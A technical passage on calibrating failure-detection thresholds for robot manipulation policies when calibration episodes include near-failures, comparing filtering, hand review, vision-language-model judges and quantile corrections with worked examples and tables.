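The first source of error is distortion of the clean scores, measured by Δ. At any score value, we can compare the share of kept clean successes scoring at or below it with the same share among all clean successes. Δ is the largest amount by which the first share exceeds the second. The second source of error is the near-failures that remain, and its size depends on D, which is defined like Δ but compares the kept near-failures with all clean successes. D is zero if, at every score value, the share of kept near-failures at or below it is no larger than the share of clean successes. In that case, the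 kept near-failures may still make the detector too conservative, but they don't add false alarms.

The distortion is a covariance. Let K be 1 if the filter keeps a clean success and 0 otherwise, and let L be 1 if its score is at most t and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two shares at t is then

Cov(L, K) / p_c,

where the covariance is over clean successes only. It is positive when clean successes that the filter keeps tend to be those that score low.

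For example, suppose 6 of 100 clean successes score above t, and the filter removes ten episodes, including three of those six. Three of the remaining 90 score above t, so the share falls from 6% to 3.3%. The covariance gives the same drop. The fraction of clean successes that are both kept and low-scoring is 0.87, whereas it would be 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.846 if the two were independent. Dividing the difference of 0.024 by 0.9 gives 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. A threshold calibrated on these 90 episodes would be too low for the full 100.

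If the ten removed episodes were the ten highest-scoring, the distortion Δ would reach its maximum of 1−p_c, or 10 points. This is the same as the earlier case of trimming by the detector's own score, where the false-alarm rate was 14.5%. If keeping an episode did not depend on its score, Δ would be zero, and the filter could remove any number of clean successes as long as enough remained.

In the worked example, 90% of clean successes would pass the filter, and the detector raises alarms on at most 5.1% of those (0.05/(1−0.027)). The calibration set contains no episodes like the other 10%, so the guarantee doesn't limit their alarm rate.

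| Alarm rate on clean successes that the filter would remove | Highest possible alarm rate on all clean successes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 14.6% |

### When the filter keeps both kinds equally often

The retained contamination rate depends on p_d and p_c only through their ratio. If the filter keeps near-failures and clean successes equally often, ε̃ equals ε. For example, removing half of each halves the number of episodes but leaves the contamination rate unchanged. With ε = 0.2, a filter that keeps near-failures half as often as clean successes reduces contamination to 11%, and one that keeps them a quarter as often reduces it to 6%.

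Filtering can also increase contamination. A filter that removes unusual-looking episodes may discard one with an odd but harmless detour and keep one in which the robot displaces a bowl with a shove it makes often. If the filter keeps 95% of near-failures and 80% of clean successes, ε rises from 20% to 23%.

Equal retention doesn't quite prove that trimming is useless, as Wang points out. The filter might remove the near-failures that matter most for the threshold and keep those that score like clean successes. But that would depend on luck in which near-failures occurred, and the developer would still have to accept any distortion of the clean scores.

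### Experiments away from robots

Wang's main experiment used a simulated regression problem, with prediction error as the score and a target false-alarm rate of 10%. On average, 20% of the 320 calibration cases were contaminated. These had inputs far from the clean ones but very small errors, so they lowered the threshold. A filter trained on separate clean data measured how unusual each input was and removed almost all of the contaminated cases. The results below are averages over 100 repetitions.

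| Calibration set | Clean cases kept | Distortion Δ, in points | False-alarm rate on clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, untrimmed | 100% | 0 | 12.9% |
| Trimmed, strict cutoff | 94.9% | 1.4 | 11.4% |
| Trimmed, medium cutoff | 97.5% | 0.8 | 10.9% |
| Trimmed, loose cutoff | 99.0% | 0.4 | 10.5% |
| Clean only | 100% | 0 | 10.2% |

The loosest cutoff worked best. All three cutoffs removed nearly all the contamination, so a stricter one only removed more clean cases. These tended to be unusual inputs, which had larger errors in this problem. More data did not remove the distortion. In a separate run with 10,000 calibration cases, the false-alarm rate after trimming was still 11.1%.

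When contaminating cases passed the filter about as often as clean ones (94.3% and 94.2%), trimming left the contamination rate at 20% and the false-alarm rate at 12.5%. Wang also started with 30% contamination and increased the separation between the two groups in steps. As the filter removed more of the contaminating cases, the false-alarm rate fell from 14.1% to 9.8%.

The filters were much worse at separating clean cases from contamination in realistic data. Wang used US census records to predict whether people were employed, with Californians as the clean group and residents of Texas, New York and Florida as the contamination. Three standard outlier detectors each kept about 95% of both groups. Trimming never changed the average coverage of clean cases by more than 0.05 percentage points. The error rate was already close to its 10% target without trimming, so there was little to correct.

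In another test, closer to the usual problem with robots, the contamination changed only the outcomes. This made the errors large and the threshold much too high, so the false-alarm rate on clean cases was 0.02% instead of the 10% target. A filter that used only the inputs could not help, because the contaminated inputs looked like all the others. Wang's bound does not cover this problem, since it limits only how far the false-alarm rate can rise above the target. A companion result limits how far the rate can fall below it, but neither result bounds the detection rate. None of the paper's experiments involves a robot.

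### Contact force, clearance and robustness margins

For a robot, the second signal can be a physical measurement. A developer could keep only the episodes in which peak contact force stayed below a limit, the arm kept a minimum clearance from obstacles, or all robustness margins, which measure how far the robot is from breaking a safety condition, were nonnegative. The threshold would still come from the detector's own score. Only the calibration episodes need the physical measurement, so a developer could record them in a laboratory with force sensors and external cameras, then deploy the detector without that equipment.

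This kind of removal suits an alarm meant to catch danger. For an alarm meant to predict task failure, it would break the guarantee for labeled successes. If 20% of successes were near-failures, and after the removal the alarm went off in 60% of those and 5% of the rest, the alarm rate on labeled successes would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60%, or 16%.

Physical signals have an advantage over the outlier detectors in Wang's experiments because they can match the definition of a near-failure. If the developer defines a near-failure as an episode with a negative margin, measures the margin exactly, and removes every near-failure, then p_c is 1 and p_d is 0. The kept episodes are exactly the clean successes, so the false-alarm guarantee holds in full for clean successes, however the margin relates to the score.

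The robot may not measure every quantity in the definition of a near-failure. Suppose 20% of successes are near-failures, most of them involving displaced objects, and the robot can measure only force. If filtering by force removes a quarter of the near-failures and no clean successes, contamination falls only from 20% to 15.8%. The force readings may also understate brief impacts, as they did in Fan and colleagues' simulations, so some episodes that exceeded the 200-newton limit may pass the filter.

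A developer could allow for such errors by removing every episode with a peak force above 150 newtons. That would catch more near-failures, but it would also remove clean successes that peaked between 150 and 200 newtons. The resulting distortion would depend on whether firm contact correlates with a high detector score.

Removing episodes also leaves fewer for calibration. In the worked example, the filter keeps 74% of successful episodes. Calibration at α = 0.05 needs at least 19 successful episodes, so a developer would have to collect 31 to have a 95% chance of keeping enough.

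Some tasks require far more successful episodes. Fan and colleagues found that even the safest policy broke a limit in 57% of its successes at turning on a microwave, 77% at moving an item from a counter to a cabinet, and almost 90% on one LIBERO task. To keep 19 clean successes on average, a developer would need about 44, 82 and 181 successes for these three tasks.

### Tight and cluttered scenes

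Clearance and contact force often correlate with the detector's score even when nothing goes wrong. In a crowded bin, the gripper must pass close to other objects and may brush against them. The bin can also differ more from the policy's training data than an open table does, and the policy's plan may be less certain. A strict clearance limit then removes many competent episodes with high scores.

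Suppose one in five clean successes takes place in a crowded bin, and the clearance limit removes all of these but no clean successes at open tables. The threshold is then based only on open tables. If the detector raises alarms on 5% of clean successes at open tables and 40% of those in crowded bins, its overall false alarm rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%. Most of the false alarms would occur in the bins, where operators would be least able to tell that the calibration was at fault.

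High force can also occur with a low detector score. Pushing a drawer shut, for example, may take a lot of force but be so routine that the score stays low. A force limit would then remove clean successes with low scores, which would raise the threshold and make the detector miss more failures.

Using a second detector as the filter is even riskier. If a developer calibrating the feature-distance score used VLA-FAIL's action-consistency score to flag suspicious episodes, the filter would tend to remove clean successes with the highest feature-distance scores, because an unfamiliar scene can raise both scores. Wang therefore recommends signals that differ between contaminated and clean cases but are unrelated to the score being calibrated among the clean ones.

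One remedy is to calibrate crowded and open scenes separately, each with its own clearance limit, because clearance may be much less closely related to the score within one kind of scene. Each kind then needs at least 19 kept episodes. A simpler precaution is to make the limit loose. The distortion cannot exceed the share of clean successes that the filter removes, so if the limit keeps 99% of them, distortion adds at most one percentage point to the false-alarm rate. In Wang's main experiment, the 99% cutoff also came closest to the target.

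### Why the cutoff has to come first

Suppose a developer has 20 clean successes and notices that the highest-scoring one had a peak force of 150 newtons, more than any other. Setting the force limit at 149 newtons deletes that episode by score, even though it looks like a safety decision. If the developer always picks the limit this way, the false-alarm rate doubles to 9.5%.

Whether the filter keeps an episode depends on that episode alone if the developer fixes the cutoff in advance, but also on the other episodes if the developer picks the cutoff after seeing the scores. In the second case, the kept episodes are no longer independent draws from one retained distribution, so the rank-based proof fails.

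Wang does give a bound for developers who choose among K cutoffs using the calibration set itself. With probability at least 1−β, the false-alarm rate for the chosen cutoff exceeds the usual level by no more than the distribution gap for that cutoff plus roughly

√(ln(2K/β) / 2N),

where N is the number of kept episodes. With ten candidate cutoffs, 74 kept episodes and β = 0.05, this allowance is 20 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 30,000 kept episodes, so the bound is of little use for physical robots.

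Choosing the cutoff on separate data avoids this penalty. A developer can test limits on one batch of episodes and calibrate on another, or set the limit from a small group of episodes known to be clean. Published limits also work. Those used by Fan and colleagues meet the requirement for calibration because they come from safety standards, hardware ratings and earlier benchmarks, not from the behavior of the policies under test. The same rule applies to the choice of signal, since switching from force to tilt because tilt gives a more convenient threshold is also a choice made after seeing the scores.

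### Certifying the result

A developer can't work out the false-alarm rate on clean successes from the contaminated scores alone, as Wang shows with a small example. Suppose 20% of labeled successes are near-failures, and half of all labeled successes score high. Clean successes and near-failures might each score high half of the time, or near-failures might never score high while 62.5% of clean successes do, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The calibration scores look the same in both cases, so any guarantee for clean successes needs information beyond those scores.

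Wang offers two kinds of certificate. The first combines separate limits on the parts of the bound: the contamination rate, how often the filter keeps each kind of episode, the distortion, and the gap for the remaining near-failures. Suppose a developer can show that at most 30% of successes are near-failures, that the filter keeps at least 85% of clean successes and at most 20% of near-failures, and that the distortion is at most 5 points. Retained contamination is then at most 9.2%. If nothing is known about how the remaining near-failures score, the certified false-alarm rate at α = 0.05 is about 19%. The certified rate can be far above the actual rate. In the main experiment, it was 27% for the loosest cutoff, while the measured rate was 10.5%.

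The second certificate is a direct test. The developer freezes the detector, runs it on new successes known to be clean, and counts the alarms. If 29 such episodes produce no alarm, the false-alarm rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. Certifying a rate below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 episodes without an alarm. The test is valid however the developer chose the threshold, even by deleting the highest scores or choosing the cutoff afterwards, because the test episodes were not used to set it.

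The test is demanding, because a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would get through 59 episodes without an alarm only 30% of the time. The test also needs clean labels, so someone has to measure or inspect those episodes. Since 59 clean successes are more than enough to calibrate a threshold directly, the audit makes most sense when the developer has a much larger contaminated set and wants to keep the threshold calibrated on that set.

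## Reviewing and relabeling suspicious episodes by hand

Automatic removal can delete a clean success just because it scored high or passed close to an obstacle. A person watching the video can often tell such an episode from a near-failure, but watching takes time. Bashari and colleagues developed Label-Trim, which reserves a limited number of reviews for the highest-scoring calibration episodes, because those determine the threshold.

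### Label-Trim step by step

1. Compute the maximum score of each of the n calibration episodes and sort the episodes by it.
2. Review the m episodes with the highest scores, where m is fixed in advance.
3. Delete the episodes that the reviewer confirms as near-failures.
4. Return the other reviewed episodes to the calibration set, however high they scored.
5. Recompute the threshold from the remaining episodes, using the same rank formula with the smaller n.

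Step 4 is what separates the method from Naive-Trim, which deletes all the highest-scoring episodes.

With 200 calibration episodes and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 10th-largest score. The developer reviews the ten highest-scoring episodes and confirms six near-failures. Removing these leaves 194 episodes, and since 0.05 × 195 is 9.75, the new threshold is the 9th-largest remaining score. The four clean successes still have the four highest scores, so the new threshold is the fifth score below the reviewed group, or the 15th-largest of the original 200. Naive-Trim would have moved the threshold to the 19th-largest.

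If those six were the only near-failures in the set, the remaining 194 episodes are exactly the clean successes, and their false-alarm rate is 9/195, or 4.6%. The rate on all labeled successes rises to about 15/201, or 7.5%, because recoveries now raise alarms too. If the alarm is meant to predict task failure, the reviewer should therefore delete only failures that the success check passed by mistake.

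### Why selective review needs its own proof

When reviewers check every episode, they keep or remove each one based only on its own label. The remaining episodes are therefore ordinary clean successes, and the usual proof still applies.

With Label-Trim, whether a near-failure gets reviewed also depends on the other calibration episodes. A clean success with a very high score takes up one of the m reviews, which may keep a near-failure from being reviewed and deleted. The new episode was never in the ranking, so it can't have this effect and is no longer interchangeable with the clean successes in the calibration set.

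Bashari and colleagues get around this with an imaginary "mirror" procedure that adds the new episode to the ranking and reviews the top m+1 of the n+1 episodes. This procedure treats all clean successes, including the new one, the same way, so the argument from ranks works again. The mirror deletes at most one more near-failure than the real procedure. The proof uses a limit on m to show that the mirror's threshold is never higher than the real one, so the mirror's false-alarm rate is an upper bound on the real rate.

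The result is their Theorem 3.1. If m ≤ α(n+1), the false-alarm rate on clean successes satisfies

a₀ ≤ α + 1/(n₀+1) − E[ (n₁′/(n₀+1)) × (1 − α − F̂₁′(Q′)) ].

Here n₀ is the number of clean successes in the calibration set, n₁′ is the number of near-failures left after the review, Q′ is the new threshold, and F̂₁′(Q′) is the share of those near-failures that score at or below Q′. The last term has the same role as in the bound for an uncleaned set.

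The term 1/(n₀+1) accounts for the mirror's extra deletion. In the example with 194 clean successes, it adds half a percentage point, raising the bound to 5.5%. With only 16 clean successes, it would add 5.9 points, which is more than α.

The condition m ≤ α(n+1) limits the reviewer to at most the j highest-scoring episodes, where j is the rank of the original threshold. The theorem also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Reviewing all n episodes is still valid even though it exceeds the limit on m, so the method may also work in other cases that this proof doesn't cover.

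### Fifty labels on large calibration sets

Bashari and colleagues tested Label-Trim with 50 reviews on the nine datasets described earlier. For comparison, they also labeled 50 randomly drawn cases and calibrated on only the normal ones, which gives a small but fully clean calibration set. The table shows averages over the six image datasets, each with 3,000 calibration images. A detection value of 1.5 means that the detector caught 1.5 times as many outliers as it did with the uncleaned set.

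| Target α | Outliers in calibration | Detection, Label-Trim | Detection, perfectly clean set | Detection, 50 random labels | False alarms, Label-Trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 3% | 1.52 | 1.55 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 5% | 1.79 | 1.96 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 1% | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 3% | 1.23 | 1.33 | 0.61 | 1.7% |
| 2% | 5% | 1.38 | 1.67 | 0.41 | 1.4% |

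At low contamination, Label-Trim did almost as well as calibrating on a clean set, and its average false-alarm rate never exceeded the target. The theorem doesn't cover the results at the 1% target, though, because the experiment used 50 reviews and the theorem allows only 30 at that target with 3,000 images.

At 5% contamination, the set contained 150 outliers, yet 50 reviews recovered most of the lost detection on the texture photographs. Detection at the 1% target rose from 12.3% to 21.3%, compared with 22.4% for the clean set. Only about 12% of the texture outliers, or roughly 18 of the 150, scored above the original threshold. Most of the others scored too low to affect the threshold much, so leaving them in made little difference. House numbers were easier to recognize and took up more of the highest scores, so 50 reviews left a larger gap, with a relative detection of 1.90 against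 2.21 for the clean set.

The small clean set failed because it had too few cases for such strict targets. A 1% target needs at least 99 clean cases, so 50 labels could never give a finite threshold. A 2% target needs 49, but when 5% of the cases are outliers, a random draw of 50 contains at least 49 normal ones only 28% of the time. In all other draws, the detector never raises an alarm. On the network data, some slightly larger clean sets led to more detected outliers on average than the perfectly clean one, but only because their false-alarm rate varied so much between draws.

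This comparison doesn't apply to most robots. At α = 0.05, 19 clean episodes are enough to set a finite threshold, so 50 labels would give a usable detector.

### Twenty episodes instead of three thousand

With 20 calibration episodes and α = 0.05, α(n+1) is 1.05, so the theorem allows one review. If the highest-scoring episode is a near-failure, deleting it leaves 19 episodes and lowers the threshold to the second-largest original score. The theorem doesn't allow the reviewer to go on and delete that episode, even if it is a near-failure too. With exactly 19 episodes, as in the surgical study of Huang and colleagues, deleting one leaves no finite threshold, so the developer has to record a replacement.

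The limit rises only from 5 reviews for 100 episodes to 25 for 500, which is too few when near-failures are common and score high. Suppose 40 of 200 episodes are near-failures and outscore every clean success. If the developer reviews ten and deletes them all, the threshold is the 19th-largest original score, which still belongs to a near-failure. Label-Trim works best when near-failures make up a smaller share than α, or when only a few of them score high.

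Hand review also needs a detector score that ranks near-failures near the top. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. Engineers graded the quality of 908 successful simulated episodes, and the researchers compared the grades with several automatic measures. Two measures of how abruptly the policy's actions changed had at least a moderate correlation with poor quality in 8 of 12 combinations of task and policy. For one policy placing objects inside others, no uncertainty measure correlated positively with poor quality. The study averaged each measure over the episode, so the results may differ if each episode's maximum is used instead.

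With so few episodes, a person can watch them all. Twenty episodes of one minute each take twenty minutes at normal speed, and the engineers in the study by Valle and colleagues graded up to 160 in one session. Full review removes near-failures wherever they rank and needs no special theorem. Label-Trim makes more sense for hundreds of episodes, or when each review requires slow work such as checking contacts frame by frame.

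### How many successes full review requires

Reviewing every episode can leave too few for calibration. If the reviewer removes 8 of 20, the remaining 12 cannot produce a finite threshold at α = 0.05.

Losses of this size are plausible. Valle and colleagues' engineers graded successful episodes as high, medium or low quality. A high-quality success was smooth and worked on the first try. A medium one could include a drop, a light collision or a second attempt. A low-quality one had problems such as repeated drops, several collisions or a long delay. Across three policies and four tasks, 34% of successes were low quality and another 22% were medium. These grades capture the recovered slips and lucky late successes that the safety benchmarks mostly miss. A developer who removed only the low-quality episodes would lose about a third of the calibration set, and removing the medium ones too would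 bring the loss to more than half.

The next table shows how many labeled successes a developer has to collect to get 19 clean ones, if episodes are independent and the reviewer makes no errors.

| Share of near-failures ε | Successes needed on average | Successes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 22 |
| 20% | 24 | 28 |
| 34% | 29 | 36 |
| 40% | 32 | 40 |
| 56% | 44 | 56 |

A developer who loses 8 of the first 20 successes should plan to collect about 40 successes in total. A policy that succeeds half the time would have to run about 80 episodes to produce that many.

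The developer can keep recording until 19 clean successes are available, without fixing the number of episodes in advance. This is valid because the decision to stop depends only on the labels. Stopping when the threshold looks good is not valid, because that decision depends on the scores.

### What reviewers can see, and how often they agree

Video doesn't show force, and it shows other violations only coarsely. In their hardware pilot, Fan and colleagues had to replace the exact limits on slips and displacement with what the front and wrist cameras could show, such as an object visibly sliding in the fingers. A person reviewing kitchen episodes this way would miss many violations, since excess force is among the most common there. If 20% of successes are near-failures and half of those can't be seen on camera, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still leaves 10 near-failures in every 90 episodes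 labeled as successes, a contamination rate of 11%.

The missed near-failures may do less harm than you would expect from the number. A camera-based detector may not register a hard press either, and in that case they barely change the threshold.

People agree fairly well on what they can see. In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether 6,500 simulated kitchen episodes had succeeded. A second person independently judged 1,000 of these and reached the same verdict on 95.4%.

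It is harder to judge how well a robot succeeded than whether it succeeded. Valle and colleagues' two engineers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how the grades were distributed, this means they gave the same grade to roughly nine episodes in ten. A third person settled the disagreements.

Two other studies used finer scales. For *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored robot episodes from 1 to 10, and the reliability of a single expert's score was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people rated 800 LIBERO videos from 1 to 5, and the correlation between single raters was 0.82. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a second rater would raise the reliability from 0.82 to 0.90 and a third to 0.93, while a ninth would add only 0.003, so two or three reviewers are probably enough.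 However, 37% of the *BOT-Scale* videos showed failures, and failures are easier than near-failures to distinguish from smooth successes. Valle and colleagues' figure is more relevant because it comes from successes alone.

A reviewer who misses a near-failure can reduce detection, while wrongly deleting a clean success increases false alarms. Label-Trim limits wrongful deletions by letting the reviewer delete at most m episodes. If all 200 episodes are clean, deleting one of the top ten raises the false-alarm rate from 5.0% to 5.5%, and deleting all ten raises it to 9.5%.

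With two reviewers, the developer can choose which error to reduce. Suppose each misses 10% of near-failures and wrongly flags 5% of clean successes, and their errors are independent.

| Delete an episode if | Near-failures missed | Clean successes deleted |
|---|---|---|
| one reviewer, working alone, flags it | 10% | 5% |
| both reviewers flag it | 19% | 0.25% |
| at least one of two reviewers flags it | 1% | 9.75% |

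Two reviewers who watch the same video tend to make the same errors, since neither can see behind the gripper. A second camera may therefore help more than a second reviewer.

Reviewers also shouldn't know the detector's scores. Someone who knows that an episode scored high may look harder for a fault, which makes the review more like deletion by score. In Label-Trim, reviewers see only suspicious episodes, so the developer could mix in some ordinary ones to hide which are suspicious.

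### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, could review the episodes instead. Lyu, Liu and colleagues measured how well this works for judging task success by comparing human verdicts on the 6,500 episodes with those of the benchmark's own success check and several automated judges.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
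|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's success check | 69.1% | 22.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, asked directly | 86.1% | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| PROVE | 96.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| PROVE-Lite, a smaller and faster version | 91.2% | 6.2% | 10.7% |

PROVE first writes down the conditions for success, using the instruction, the starting scene and a generated picture of the goal. It then checks these conditions against the real final images, without using the generated picture again. PROVE reached 96.9% running on GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, so the improvement comes more from the procedure than from the model.

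The first row matters for calibration even without an automated judge. The published rates imply that RoboCasa-365's success check passed about 2,975 episodes and that people considered about 611 of them failures. About one in five labeled successes was therefore a failure, such as a mug lying on its side under the coffee dispenser. Fan and colleagues scored the same benchmark for safety.

Suppose 20% of the labeled successes in a calibration set are really failures, and a judge screens the set. At the error rates in the table, asking GPT-6.1 Sol directly would reduce that share to about 4.0%, and using PROVE would reduce it to about 1.5%. The direct judge would also delete 13% of the genuine successes. If it tended to delete odd-looking ones, which may have high detector scores, the false-alarm rate would rise noticeably. These estimates may be optimistic, because failures that got past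 the first check could be harder to recognize than others.

Lyu, Liu and colleagues report that PROVE's remaining errors mostly involve switching on appliances and closing things completely, where the final images don't clearly show brief states, hidden contact or millimeter gaps. The judge also receives images from only six moments at the end of an episode, each captured by three cameras. It can detect a mug that ends up on its side but would miss one that slipped midway through the episode and arrived upright, so it can't replace a person looking for near-failures.

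Judges that sample the whole episode can still miss short events. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) used vision-language models to judge task success in generated robot videos, with 16 frames per episode, ten spread over the whole video and six over its second half. In a 30-second episode, this would sample the first half about every three seconds, and a one-second slip could easily fall between two frames. Even on task success, the best-agreeing pair of judges agreed only moderately, and the researchers used that pair's consensus.

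### Cutting out the near-failure

A developer who needs to keep every episode might cut out only the bad part. If an object slips between steps 58 and 75, the developer drops those steps and takes the maximum score over the rest, so 20 episodes still give 20 calibration scores.

But the detector scores each new episode uncut. The new episode's maximum score covers every step, while some calibration maxima cover only the calm steps, so the scores are no longer exchangeable. Suppose 20% of successes include a recovery, and the detector raises an alarm on all of those and on 5% of clean successes. The false-alarm rate on labeled successes is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24%.

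The damage is smaller for clean successes if the reviewer cuts only near-failures. The shortened episodes then act like near-failures with low scores, and the bound α/(1−ε) from the analysis of contaminated sets still applies. But cutting doesn't make up for missing clean data. With 12 clean successes and 8 shortened episodes, the threshold is finite, but the guaranteed limit for clean successes is still 1/13, as it is with the 12 alone. If the reviewer also cuts high-scoring moments out of clean successes, the bound no longer applies.

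To cut out a near-failure, the reviewer must mark where it begins and ends, which is harder than noticing it. For *RoboGaze* (2026), two people independently annotated each of 914 videos generated by models of robot scenes. Their kappa for whether a failure occurred was 0.74. When they marked the same event, their time spans overlapped for an average of 61% of the total time that either had marked. For two 2-second spans, that is an offset of about half a second, and a cut misplaced by that much may leave the highest score in the episode.

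Abrupt events are easier to time. The annotator for *RoboInF* (2026) marked contact events in 16 robot episodes twice, at least a day apart, and the two marks differed by 0.05 seconds on average. Excess force on LIBERO typically lasts about that long.

Some near-failures have no clear end. If a bowl is displaced, for example, the cut would have to run to the end of the episode. Smoothing also keeps the score high after the event. With the smoothing that VLA-FAIL uses for its action-consistency score, 35% of a rise remains ten planning steps after the raw score returns to normal.

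### A separate threshold for recoveries

Another way to keep every episode is to calculate separate thresholds for clean successes and recoveries. Each class then needs at least 19 episodes at α = 0.05. If one success in five is a recovery, collecting 19 recoveries takes 95 successes on average, and about 130 successes are needed for a 95% chance of getting that many.

The harder problem is that an episode's class is unknown while it is running. An object that slips may be caught again or may fall later in the episode. Using the higher threshold for every episode keeps false alarms within α for both classes. But if recoveries score highest, that threshold is the 95th percentile of their scores, which is even higher than a threshold from the mixed set. Using the lower threshold for every episode is the same as removing the recoveries from calibration.

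The approach can work if the robot can observe the event that starts a recovery. Fan and colleagues note that standard grippers report whether they are holding something, so the detector can use one threshold until the gripper loses the object and another afterwards. The developer calibrates the first threshold on the highest score before any slip in each labeled success, and the second on the highest score after a slip in each labeled success that had one. Each threshold is then compared with the same kind of score used to calibrate it, so the proof by ranks applies to both. With α = 0.05 for both thresholds and slips in 20% of successes, the false-alarm rate on labeled successes is at most 5% + 0.2 × 5%, or 6%.

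Relabeling recovered slips as a separate group keeps them from raising the threshold for the rest of the task. After a slip, the detector compares the episode with others in which the robot slipped and recovered, so it can still miss a failure that starts the same way.

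## Correcting the threshold without removing episodes

A developer can also keep every episode, including near-failures, and change only the rank of the score used as the threshold. One correction assumes nothing about near-failures' scores and can only raise the threshold. Another uses those scores and usually lowers it. Both aim for a false-alarm rate of α on clean successes, so they suit an alarm meant to detect danger rather than predict task failure.

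### The worst-case correction

Contamination can raise the false-alarm rate on clean successes to α/(1−ε) at most. To cancel this, the developer calibrates at the stricter level

α′ = α(1−ε).

The false-alarm rate on clean successes is then at most α, regardless of how the near-failures score. In their work on prediction intervals, Zhang and colleagues credit this correction to Barber and colleagues and prove that, with enough data, no smaller correction guarantees this limit in every case. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, α′ is 0.04. If the developer used 0.045 instead and every near-failure scored low, the rate on clean successes would be about 0.045/0.8, or 5.6%.

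A level of 0.04 needs at least 24 episodes, so a set of 19 no longer gives a finite threshold. At ε = 46%, the RoboCasa-365 average, the level is 0.027 and the minimum is 37 episodes. With 100 episodes and ε = 0.2, the threshold rises from the fifth-largest score to the fourth-largest. Raising it is correct if near-failures score low, but if they score high, the threshold was already too high and the correction raises it further.

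Suppose the scores of clean successes, near-failures and real failures are normally distributed with means of 0, 1.9 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The calibration set is very large, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05. The uncorrected threshold is 2.63, which detects 64% of failures and raises alarms on only 0.4% of clean successes. The worst-case correction raises the threshold to 2.78 to guard against these already rare false alarms, and detection falls to 59%.

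The correction also makes the threshold slightly less robust to near-failures. Zhang and colleagues show that near-failures can push an uncorrected threshold arbitrarily high once ε reaches α. With the correction, this happens once ε reaches α/(1+α), which is about 4.8% when α is 5%.

If near-failures tend to score higher than clean successes across the whole range of scores, false alarms need no correction. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for particle physics, where traces of a real signal can leak into the reference data. The physicists call this failing safe because a contaminated reference makes them less likely to announce a false discovery. But a robot failure detector that errs in the same direction misses failures.

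### Solving for the clean threshold

To lower an inflated threshold, the developer needs to know something about how near-failures score. Let F(q) be the share of labeled successes that score at or below q, and let F₀(q) and F₁(q) be the same shares among clean successes and near-failures. Then

F(q) = (1−ε)F₀(q) + εF₁(q).

The developer wants the threshold at which F₀(q) = 1−α. Substituting this gives

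F(q) = (1−α)(1−ε) + εF₁(q).

The right-hand side is the quantile of the labeled successes at which to set the threshold. For α = 0.05, ε = 0.2 and F₁(q) = 0.4, it is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84, so the threshold should be at the 84th percentile instead of the 95th. With 100 episodes, that is the 16th-largest score instead of the fifth-largest. The detector then raises alarms on 5% of clean successes and 60% of near-failures, or 16% of all labeled successes.

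F₁ depends on q, so q appears on both sides. The developer can solve the equation by going through the calibration scores from smallest to largest and computing

F̂₀(q) = (F̂(q) − εF̂₁(q)) / (1−ε)

at each one, where the hats mark estimates. The threshold is the first score at which F̂₀ reaches 1−α.

Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025) use the same equation for image classifiers in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*. They point out that F₁(q) must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the target to between the 76th and 96th percentiles in the example. The 96th is the worst-case correction, which assumes that every near-failure scores below the threshold. They also show when the correction lowers the threshold. For robots, this happens if fewer than 95% of near-failures score at or below the uncorrected threshold.

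In the bell-curve example, F₁(q) is 0.4 at the clean threshold of 1.64. With that threshold, the detector catches 91% of failures, up from 64% before the correction.

### When ε or F₁ is wrong

The next table shows what happens in the same example if the developer knows F₁ exactly but assumes the wrong contamination rate. The true rate is 20%.

| Assumed ε | False-alarm rate on clean successes | Detection rate on failures |
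|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.4% | 64% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 77% |
| 15% | 2.4% | 85% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 91% |
| 25% | 9.2% | 95% |
| 30% | 14.3% | 97% |

Guessing ε too low reduces detection somewhat, but guessing it ten percentage points too high almost triples the false-alarm rate. In a large sample, a low guess keeps the clean false-alarm rate at or below α as long as the threshold it produces flags at least a share α of near-failures. For the worst-case correction, a high guess is the safe one instead.

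Errors in F₁ have a simpler effect. If the developer assumes the value f at the chosen threshold, the false-alarm rate on clean successes is

α + [ε/(1−ε)] × (F₁(q) − f).

The correction becomes less reliable as near-failures become more common. Each ten percentage points of error in F₁ shift the false-alarm rate by 2.5 points at ε = 0.2 and by 8.5 points at ε = 0.46.

Suppose the developer has reviewed ten near-failures and four of them score below the candidate threshold. The estimate of F₁ is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 74%. The target could then be anywhere from the 78th to the 91st percentile, which is the 21st-largest to the ninth-largest of 100 scores. If the developer sets the threshold at the 84th percentile and the true F₁ there is 74%, the detector raises alarms on 13% of clean successes. A cautious developer could use the upper end of the interval, which gives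 the 91st percentile and is still an improvement on the 95th.

The ten near-failures must also be a random sample of all near-failures. A developer who found them by reviewing the highest-scoring episodes would estimate F₁ as close to zero and place the threshold near the 76th percentile. In the bell-curve example, that threshold raises alarms on 11% of clean successes.

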